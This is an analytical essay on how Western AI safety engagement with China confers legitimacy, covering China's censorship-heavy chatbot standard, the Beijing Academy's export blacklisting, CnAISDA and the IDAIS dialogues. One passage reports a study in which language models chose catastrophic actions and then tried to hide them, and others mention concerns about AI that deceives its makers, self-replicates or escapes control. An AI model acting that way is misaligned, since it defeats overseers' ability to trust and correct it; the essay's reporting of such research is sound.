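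An audience may mistake attendance for certification even if nobody lies to it. Suppose an official attends a summit and a newspaper reports that his country has "joined" an AI safety effort. A company from that country then advertises that it follows the summit's principles, and a hospital abroad assumes that somebody has examined the company's model. A purchasing manager might not ask who ran the tests, as a specialist probably would. People may also expect a body with "AI safety" in its name to carry out inspections.

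The one real certification for Chinese chatbots comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company must file a model with the regulator and meet its standards before launching the model in China. Foreigners who respect this process as safety regulation need to know what the standards require.

### What a Chinese model must do to count as safe

Alex Colville examined them for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship. He argues that Western researchers who see China's views on AI safety converging with their own have overlooked how much political control "safety" includes in China. The text of the main standard supports his argument.

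The standard is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April and which took effect that November. It lists 31 safety risks. The first group covers content that violates "the socialist core values concept", and its first two items are "Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system" and "Endangering national security and national interest and harming the national image." Under this wording, an accurate answer that embarrasses China could count as unsafe.

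Much of the list would be familiar in other countries, including the promotion of terrorism, discrimination by sex or age, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, had also translated a 2024 forerunner. In its introduction to that earlier translation, it described some of the risks as widely recognized and others as specific to "the tightly censored Chinese internet".

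To assess a model, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from it, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers ask. The provider needs at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions sampled from this set.

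A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The chatbot has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image, which presumably pushes it toward the official account.

The standard's numbers also weaken the criticism somewhat. Three of the 31 risks are overtly political: subversion, harm to national interests or image, and separatism or threats to national unity. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each, or 150 of the 2,000, compared with at least 450 on the nine kinds of discrimination. But a company could devote far more of its tests to political speech, because these are minimums and an item such as "false and harmful information" can also cover politics.

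Colville found more explicit examples in a set of sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write and its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as a danger to national unity. They are weaker evidence than the standard because no regulator had to adopt them. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's recommended none and praised the government's work in preserving ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's suggested some, along with government-sponsored programs. One question to three chatbots can't show how often this happens, but the answers are what one would expect from the standard.

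Colville bases his argument about approval on the fact that ten of the 17 companies behind the December commitments also helped with the standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. He reasons that when these companies promised red teaming, they probably meant the kind of test the standard describes. A foreigner who welcomes their promise as proof of shared values may therefore also be welcoming tests for forbidden opinions.

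That inference is plausible but uncertain. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in China must meet the standard whether or not it agrees with it, so helping to draft it is weak evidence of what the company meant by a separate promise. The company may well test for both political content and dangerous chemistry. Colville himself thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks. He wants them to be clear about the word's different meanings, which is a much smaller demand than ending the talks.

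Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' English title for the standard was "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the text mainly concerned accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The shared word therefore came partly from translators at an American university. A reader who saw the same rules labeled "content security" might never have connected them with the dangers that Western scientists discuss.

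### Severe risks in Chinese documents and research

The bodies that wrote the political rules have also written about severe risks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of the standard, came from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The same document contained the list headed by socialist core values.

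The 2025 standard has no such clause on deception, self-replication or weapons. The drafters may have lost interest in these subjects or moved them elsewhere. According to Concordia AI, TC260 published a draft plan in January 2025 for future standards that included loss of control and the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI couldn't tell whether work had begun on the proposed guide to preventing loss of control.

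TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is better evidence of concern. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's warning that extremists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems. One of the framework's remedies is to keep such material out of training data. Its drafters also wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. But the framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

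Sheehan and Singer concluded that Beijing published the framework mainly for a domestic audience, although it came with an official English translation. The regulator released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where a diplomatic document would have had a better audience, and the previous version had quickly led to work on Chinese technical standards. State media still promoted the framework abroad. China Daily quoted a commentator who called the measures proof of China's "openness and willingness to cooperate" and said that they offered "a China solution" to global AI governance. Beijing was therefore able to seek foreign approval of its program without a joint meeting.

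This work has continued. In April 2026 TC260 finished consulting on draft ethical guidelines that list the weakening of human control as one of five main categories of risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by September 2026 the committee had issued a third version of its framework, and China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI.

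Chinese scientists study these risks directly. In a March 2025 paper that Concordia AI summarizes, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua University ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models made decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them. Another team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, studied whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves by judging critiques of its work, and then critiques of those critiques. These papers show that some Chinese researchers work on the same problems as their foreign colleagues, but they are much weaker evidence of what the government will require of companies.

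It is harder to tell how widely officials share the concern. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements from both countries and printed TC260's warning about self-replicating AI alongside its rules on illegal information. They looked for people who acknowledged the risks, so their collection can't show how common such people are. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned about unchecked competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* found that, at one of China's large internet conferences, experts did most of the talking about severe risks and the official summaries of the main sessions didn't address AI safety.

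Colville and Colville's critics therefore both describe the program accurately. China has binding rules that control political speech and a growing body of mostly non-binding work on severe risks. This makes general praise a bad idea. A foreign minister who praises "China's AI safety rules" is mostly praising censorship, because the binding rules are the ones that control political speech. Praising a particular experiment on deceptive models avoids this problem because it endorses only that experiment.

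### Accepting a nuclear program

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where they could accept a country's program without approving of its rulers. In October 2025, Donald Trump told reporters on Air Force One that North Korea was "sort of a nuclear power". SeungHwan Kim (2026), in *When Recognition Becomes a Risk*, argues that the remark gave Pyongyang something it had wanted for decades, and that its negotiators could point out that even the American president acknowledged their arsenal. Kim also fears that South Koreans will trust American protection less and want nuclear weapons of their own.

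Trump's remark conferred no legal status. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the title of nuclear-weapon state for countries that tested a device before 1967, and a president can't change that with a remark. Four days later, Japan's prime minister said that Trump had reaffirmed the goal of complete denuclearization. Kim cites a finding that 76.2% of South Koreans favored getting nuclear weapons, but it comes from a 2024 study that predates the remark, so it can't show the remark's effect. His argument is a forecast about bargaining, and it is reasonable if American officials keep repeating the phrase.

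A formal decision gave India much more. India had never joined the treaty, and it had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, normally required buyers that the treaty did not recognize as nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from this rule. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its pause in testing. Inspections would cover 14 of India's 22 power reactors built or under construction.

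The exemption let India import reactors and fuel. India had been short of uranium, and it soon signed supply agreements with several countries. Critics objected that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. The exemption did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty or admit it to the group, and China later opposed its membership.

India's case also involved all three kinds of signal. It had taken part in negotiations and made commitments, and inspectors could certify that nobody was diverting material from the listed civilian facilities. Inspectors had no such role at the military sites, yet the political message covered the whole program. In a 2005 joint statement, George W. Bush had called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", praising its conduct while avoiding the words "nuclear-weapon state".

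Relaxing export controls on advanced AI chips would resemble the Indian exemption far more closely than a workshop would. The suppliers could change what India was able to buy, but scientists who meet to discuss model testing have no such control over a Chinese laboratory's purchases. Trump's remark is closer to what might go wrong at an AI meeting, where a visiting official could casually describe China as a responsible AI power.

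The nuclear comparison has limits. Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in an article on the pitfalls of nuclear analogies that AI and nuclear technology differ in their properties and in how they affect security, and that a Cold War frame leaves out everyone except the two great powers. Also, no AI treaty specifies which countries may have advanced systems, so an American official's praise for China's program neither blurs an established distinction nor gives China a recognized rank.

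### Wording that limits the approval

The title of a joint statement should name the danger under discussion. An official who wants to defend political censorship would find little use for a statement "on preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons", but more for one "on AI safety". The Bletchley Declaration referred fairly specifically to risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", although a newspaper reader would have seen little beyond the word "safety".

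A statement that uses the word "safety" should define it. The plainest definition would be: "In this document, safety means preventing accidents, loss of human control and the use of AI to cause mass casualties. It does not cover limits on political speech." Chinese participants might be unable to sign the second sentence. The first may be enough, since it leaves limits on political speech out of the definition without asking them to criticize their government.

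Participants should agree on the definition in both languages. In its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reported that Chinese writing had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. The ordinary Chinese term can mean that a machine has stopped working as intended or that people can no longer manage it. Two delegations could therefore endorse the same phrase but run different tests, one for malfunctions and the other for resistance to a shutdown command.

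If nobody tested anything, the statement should say so near the top: "The participants did not evaluate any model, company or national regulation." Lord Carrington's experience with recognition is a reason not to expect too much from a disclaimer, and a company can leave it out of an advertisement. But a journalist or a competitor could then quote the disclaimer in response. If participants did run a test, the statement should name the model and version, the risk they tested for, and who chose the questions.

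Organizers can also keep commitments separate from certification by not giving companies seals or logos to put on their products and by scheduling a public review of the promises a year later. A company that signed and did nothing would then have to explain itself to the people whose approval it had sought.

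## What state-linked institutions gain

A Chinese institute that takes part in a joint statement will gain something even if the signatories declare in it that nobody evaluated China's AI program. Its staff can name their foreign partners on a website, in a grant application or in a letter to a ministry. Chinese universities, academies and state laboratories compete for money, people and official attention, so one institute's gain may come partly at the expense of others.

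The most visible gain is a reputation abroad, which an institution can also display at home. When scientists met in London in April 2026 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Tsinghua University published a Chinese notice whose headline named the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio first, ahead of two of its own professors. Contact can also bring partners. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red teaming. Foreign partners presumably also help a laboratory hire researchers who want to work with them. If foreigners accept an institution as China's national counterpart, it hears from them first and can decide which other Chinese bodies to involve.

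An institution's influence on its own ministries is harder to observe. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese academics often bring policy ideas and international perspectives to the leadership, so foreign contacts are part of what they offer. In February 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates conflicts. The next month it published a Chinese-language report on how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI. The introduction cited both sets of talks, and one chapter proposed domestic measures for governments. The center had turned its foreign contacts into policy advice, but that doesn't show that any ministry took the advice more seriously because of the talks.

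### The Beijing Academy's protest

The clearest case of an institution using AI safety engagement as a credential began on 25 March 2025, when the US Commerce Department added 80 organizations from several countries, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to its Entity List. Exports to the foreign organizations on this list require a license. The academy, which opened in 2018, builds AI models and hosts a prestigious yearly conference.

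In its notice *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the listing by saying that the academy and a Beijing company had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernization. Specifically, it said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". It named no model, chip or military customer, so an outsider can't check the charge from the notice.

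Anyone sending the academy goods covered by American export rules, including some made outside the United States, now needs a license, which officials refuse by default. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is on the list. It adds a body by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. Even if the academy's safety record persuaded the State Department, the academy would stay on the list if the Defense Department voted against removing it.

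The academy protested the next day in a statement quoted in Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025). It said it was "shocked" that Washington had listed a "private, non-profit research organization", called the decision groundless and asked Washington to withdraw it. It added that it shared its research openly and actively participated in international dialogues on "AI security". Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, rendered the phrase as "AI safety". Cheng also reported that, by the academy's count, it had openly released nearly 100 datasets and about 200 models, and that the models had been downloaded more than 600 million times.

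The academy did have a record of contact with foreign experts on AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in October 2024, describes safety sessions at the academy's two most recent conferences, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell. It also notes that senior figures at the academy had expressed concern about extreme risks.

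This record doesn't rebut the American charge. A laboratory can send people to safety dialogues while building models for an army, and an army can download an open model as easily as anyone else. The academy offered the record as evidence of good character, hoping readers would doubt that such an institution did what the bureau alleged. Its managers evidently thought the dialogues worth citing in their defense, but that doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. Even the Chinese government seems not to have used the point. In the remarks that Global Times quotes, the foreign and commerce ministries complained of hegemonism and illicit sanctions but didn't mention safety dialogues. They were defending dozens of listed bodies at once, though, and most of those probably had no safety work to mention.

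Chen, in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*, quotes the academy as calling itself "non-governmental", while IAPS and Singer and colleagues both describe it as government-backed. Six weeks before that statement, it had helped launch an association that claims to represent China. The academy could be private and still represent the country, as a private sports federation does when it fields a national team. But an institution accused of military work benefits from seeming distant from the state, even if it also needs to seem close enough for foreigners to treat it as China's counterpart.

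The listing didn't make contact with the academy illegal. The Entity List restricts trade and technology transfers but not non-commercial contact, according to Elmgren and colleagues. They add that the boundary is unclear for a technical subject such as AI, and they expect a listing to scare people off.

In March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where companies also recruit, announced a rule that in effect barred papers from Chinese companies under US sanctions, such as Huawei, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the organizers reversed the rule after four days and apologized, saying they had meant it to cover only a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. By then Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn funding for scientists' attendance and called for a boycott,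 and some Chinese scientists had refused to help oversee paper reviews. Resentment continued after the reversal. Chinese institutions can therefore lose foreign contact because of American caution or decisions at home, whatever the quality of their safety work.

The academy kept its place in the association. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that removal from American lists was also the request he heard most often from Chinese contacts in July 2026. He names two companies lobbying for it, Alibaba and Tencent, which suggests that the wish to get off such lists has little to do with safety dialogues in particular.

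### A counterpart for foreign institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has its origins in the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 the institutes' international network first met in San Francisco. China was not one of the network's ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting.

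DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports three guesses about China's absence. Chinese ministries may have been slow to create an institute, the organizers may have preferred like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Each guess assumes that China needed its own institute to take part fully.

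At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, Chinese panelists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues report that over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, several bid to become the national institute, and websites appeared in the name of a Chinese institute before the government had announced one.

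Eight existing institutions formed CnAISDA, which launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. On its website it described itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad, and it appeared in the summit's official list of side events as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute. According to Tsinghua University, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council, also said at the launch that it represented the Chinese side. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning body, later confirmed that the government backed it.

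The association's design suggests that foreign demand shaped it. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that the association still had no budget or dedicated staff, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. It would have needed engineers and some authority over companies to test Chinese models, but it could receive foreign delegations with little more than well-known names, an address and a website the visitors could read.

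Domestic politics mattered too. CnAISDA doesn't supervise anyone, although the Communist Party's leadership had called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and some observers expected a Chinese institute to carry it out. Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the coalition spared officials from choosing among the rival bidders. Canada, France and India had already built their own institutes out of existing organizations.

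By the summer of 2026, foreigners were using the channel. On 18 July the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how countries might accept one another's safety standards. Foreign attendance is modest evidence that outsiders accept the association's claim to represent China, though some may have come only to hear Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who opened the meeting.

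Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international AI organization sponsored by China would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries founded that organization on 16 July 2026, with its headquarters in Shanghai, but the association held its meeting two days later and announced plans for more exchanges with institutes abroad. The new organization has a different job so far, which is to bring governments together, with a focus on training and infrastructure for developing countries. Official talks between Washington and Beijing may be a bigger threat to the association's standing, since ministries that can speak directly have less need of an intermediary.

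### How choosing a counterpart lifts one body over its rivals

Before CnAISDA existed, foreign institutes that wanted a Chinese partner had to choose one themselves. In the IAPS study, a guide for these institutes, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest reviewed public sources to find government-linked Chinese bodies whose work resembled that of the British and American institutes. They named the five they thought most promising and suggested topics for each. The table compares their choices with the association's membership. A dash marks an institution that was not among the five.

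| Institution | What it is | Topic suggested by IAPS | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed laboratory | International cooperation | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed laboratory | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Think tank in the industry ministry | Evaluations | Yes |
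| Tsinghua University | University (IAPS chose its Institute for AI International Governance) | International cooperation | Yes |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Standards | No |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Industrial development body under the industry ministry | — | Yes |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | — | Yes |
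| Peking University | University | — | Yes |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | — | Yes |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Safety institute for the city of Beijing | — | No |

Four of the five became part of the association four months later. Elmgren and Guest had chosen prominent bodies with government ties and safety work, and whoever assembled the association probably wanted the same things, so the study shouldn't be credited with their inclusion.

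Still, a published selection could help the institutions on it. Suppose a foreign safety institute has money for one Chinese partnership. Its staff consult the study, write to a laboratory on the list and run a joint test with it. The next foreign delegation sees the joint test and writes to the same laboratory, which now has experience and a responsive contact. An equally good laboratory that missed the first invitation falls further behind each time, and a ministry that wants advice on foreign thinking will naturally call the laboratory that foreign delegations visit. Nobody seems to have tracked invitations closely enough to measure this effect.

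Eight institutions share the title of national counterpart through the coalition, but they don't benefit equally. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Three of the four co-hosts of the July 2026 meeting were parts of Tsinghua, and two of the three keynote speakers were from there.

An institute can survive being left out of the association, at least if its director is well known. The association did not list the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as a member, but it included the institute's director, Zeng Yi, among its experts. Zeng also had a post at the Institute of Automation, so he was hardly an outsider. He had shown the United Nations a slide about a Chinese safety network in September 2024. Beijing Normal University (2025) reports that in 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University inaugurated another international research network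 on AI.

A foreign institute can limit how much it favors one body by choosing partners topic by topic, as IAPS recommended, and by publishing its reasons. For TC260, IAPS advised foreigners to approach the individuals who had worked on AI safety standards instead of the whole committee. Approaching individuals gives the institution less to boast about, which matters more when its other work is objectionable.

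### Whether a safety role protects other work

Critics worry that a respected safety partner becomes awkward to punish or even question. Like the Beijing Academy, the China Center for Information Industry Development belongs to the association and has alleged or acknowledged military ties. It has a military-industry arm that, by its own description, offers testing services and helps turn the products of military-civilian innovation into usable goods. Singer and colleagues found the center's membership the most surprising, since it had played little part in international AI policy. A foreign official who meets the association may lend some respectability to the military-industry arm without knowing it exists.

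Two American decisions suggest that a safety role does not protect anyone. The Commerce Department put both the academy and the AI company Zhipu on its trade blacklist. It listed Zhipu in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments. In the Federal Register, the department said that Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernization. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the company said this had no factual basis.

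But both cases concern export-control officials, who have access to intelligence and are probably the least likely to be impressed by a safety pledge. University administrators and conference organizers know much less and might be easier to reassure. Failures are also easier to see than successes, because the committee would not publish a notice if it spared an institution for its safety work.

Defenders of contact reply that it strengthens the people inside these institutions who care about safety. Singer and colleagues argue that the Bletchley summit and international statements by scientists made AI safety a respectable policy topic in China, and that the association gave its members more political capital. They cite an official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI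 Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping spoke in July 2026 of measures to "forestall loss of control". This fits their account, but Chinese leaders could have reached the same view by watching AI systems become more capable. Singer and colleagues also relied on dozens of interviews, and people who worked to create the association would have had reason to call it influential.

Two contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* came away from the Shanghai conference with different impressions. Graylin found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo thought that China's safety community had "come a long way" and praised Shanghai AI Lab's tools for testing models. Both may be right, because Graylin was describing companies and Triolo was mostly describing specialist institutes.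 Contact could have strengthened the institutes without yet changing what the companies do. Triolo also pointed out that Shanghai AI Lab builds its own models as well as testing those of other developers. Its safety work may therefore win trust for its own products, a commercial version of the shield that critics fear.

Researchers could test the claim about shielding on the outsiders whose behavior it describes. They could show several hundred university research officers a description of a foreign laboratory with military contracts, and give half of them a version with an added sentence about the laboratory's part in safety dialogues. If the officers who read that sentence approved more partnerships, that would show that shielding works on that audience. Foreign partners' records would also help, especially if they showed that staff asked fewer questions about military work after a safety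 project began.

The claim about strengthening concerns power inside the institution, and the facts needed to test it are less public. They include how many people work on safety, whether their budget grew faster than the rest, and whether they have ever delayed a model's release or stopped a military contract. A test would also have to compare the institution with similar Chinese ones that had no foreign partners, because interest in AI safety grew in many places during these years. An institution could have both a stronger safety team and a better-protected military laboratory.

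The listing of the Beijing Academy offers a partial test because it made foreign contact harder from a known date. A decline in the academy's safety work after March 2025 could mean either that managers who did the work to impress foreigners had lost their reason to continue, or that sincere researchers had lost foreign support they depended on. Work that foreigners were never likely to see would be more telling, such as internal tests that led the academy to change a model before releasing it. If the academy did such work before the listing and kept it up afterward, its safety role was more than a credential.

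## What individual scientists gain

Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. When he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, other computer scientists already knew his work, so signing a statement with a famous foreigner like Geoffrey Hinton could do little for his reputation among them. But it could still make him more useful as an adviser. Officials who need advice on AI risk probably can't follow his theorems, so they may judge a scientist partly by who else takes him seriously.

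Junior researchers have more to gain among their peers. Signatories of the dialogues' statements include a doctoral student in Zurich and assistant professors at Tsinghua and Peking universities. They might meet future co-authors at the meetings, but reviewers would still judge their papers on the work.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao convened the first dialogue in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. According to IDAIS, as the series is called, the Safe AI Forum supports the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Each meeting lasts a few days and produces a joint statement. In the table, a dash means the published accounts mention no contact with officials.

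| Meeting | Subject of the statement | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks | — |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies itself, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps build weapons of mass destruction | Scientists met senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Policymakers joined on the second day |
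| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people or escape their control | Scientists met senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | — |

The statements ask governments to act. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that, within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The Venice text, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to prove to their domestic authorities that their systems won't cross the Beijing red lines. Chinese signatories have therefore publicly asked for stricter rules in China as well as abroad.

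IDAIS lists 47 signatories, most of them with employers and titles, and doesn't sort them by country. It lists Yao with his deanships, Hinton with his Turing Award and Nobel Prize, and Mary Robinson as a former president of Ireland, but it gives no title for Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Chinese officials know who she is, but a foreign reader might take her for another computer scientist.

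*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dialogues as Track II, meaning unofficial. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes them, so this is partly the organizers' own description. The label mostly fits, though one signatory of the Venice statement was an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator.

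### Influence before and after the dialogues

The best-known Chinese participants had influence with officials before they signed anything. Singer and colleagues report that Fu led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar, chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Because organizers want participants with connections, listing those connections can't show that the dialogues created any.

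Yao may not owe his standing in China to safety engagement, though he is the most tempting example of such a gain. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024, the year of the Beijing dialogue, but according to Singer and colleagues the letter praised his scientific work. That summer Yao told a conference in Shanghai that if humanity did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated." He evidently felt safe saying so publicly in China, but Xi's letter and his own fame are at least as likely to explain this as his foreign contacts are.

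The expert who reached the Party's leaders most directly seems to have done so without the IDAIS dialogues. aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the July 2025 World AI Conference, says that Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI that April. IDAIS does not list him among the signatories from the three dialogues held before then. At the conference, Zheng warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, so a scientist with that worry could reach the leadership by another route.

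The dialogues clearly gave the scientists an occasion to meet senior Chinese officials, to whom they presented their statements in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. A minister who might put off a local professor may agree to meet Hinton, and the Chinese participants then have a reason to follow up. IDAIS says that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this is the hosts' account of their own meeting, and officials are often polite to distinguished visitors.

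If the participants had become very influential, their main worry should by now be prominent in Chinese policy. Chan wrote in *China is scared of AI* in September 2026 that existential risk from AI is not central to Chinese policymaking, and that officials worry more about political and social risks. He saw only limited signs of change. But MIRI records that when Xi spoke about loss of control that July, he also called for early warning and emergency response systems. The signatories had asked for much of this, though Xi may have got it from Zheng, the security services or the news.

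On this evidence, taking part probably gave people who were already advisers better material and a few more meetings. There is no good example of a Chinese scientist whom officials ignored until foreigners took an interest. Such a case would be hard to spot from outside, since ministries don't publish which scientists they consult.

### Whether standing passes from a person to the state

A reader in Jakarta who learns that Hinton and Xue have signed a statement together may think better of Xue. She would think better of the Chinese government as well only if she believed that Xue had in some sense acted on its behalf. Official titles, selection by the state and official hosts each make that easier to believe.

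An official title links a person to an institution, and it matters most to people who haven't heard of him. Listing a scientist as "adviser to the State Council" would associate him with the government, whereas "Professor, Tsinghua University" associates him with a university.

Selection by the state goes further, because a government that chose a delegate can fairly claim some credit for him. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated the representatives on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which selects its members differently. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) says that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and serve in a personal capacity. A Chinese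 scientist would therefore be his government's nominee on the first panel but not on the second, even if he said the same things on both.

Unofficial talks can also be framed as talks between countries. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (October 2025) refers to "the two sides" and lists delegation members from both countries. It is laid out like a document from a negotiation between two states, although none of the participants spoke for a government.

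When an official body hosts a conference, news coverage of the scientists who speak there also names the host. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026), published by the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, reported that two laureates had addressed the opening of the Beijing Academy's conference. The academy benefited without either of them having to say anything about it. IDAIS's Shanghai meeting carried more of this risk than its Venice meeting, because the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab was a partner in Shanghai, while the Berggruen Institute, a private foundation, was a partner in Venice.

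Employers also claim some of the credit. Tsinghua's Chinese notice about London put Bengio first in its headline, but the English headline begins with "Tsinghua experts" and names no foreigner. Two headlines are weak evidence, but they suggest that the university used Bengio's name to impress readers at home and its own name to impress readers abroad.

A participant can also use her standing on her country's behalf. In February 2025 Fu wrote an op-ed in the South China Morning Post defending open-source AI, a field in which many of the leading developers are Chinese. According to Singer and colleagues, she directly challenged Bengio, with whom she had signed two statements. Readers who knew that she took severe risks seriously had a reason to hear her out. But that credibility came from her own record, and it would have helped a Chinese official without such a record much less.

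The scientists' legitimacy did not carry over to their organizations in the eyes of one important audience, US export-control officials. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy signed the dialogue statements, two of them at both Beijing and Venice. The chief executive and chief scientist of Zhipu also signed. Their signatures did not keep either organization off the US Entity List, though export-control officials were always unlikely to be swayed.

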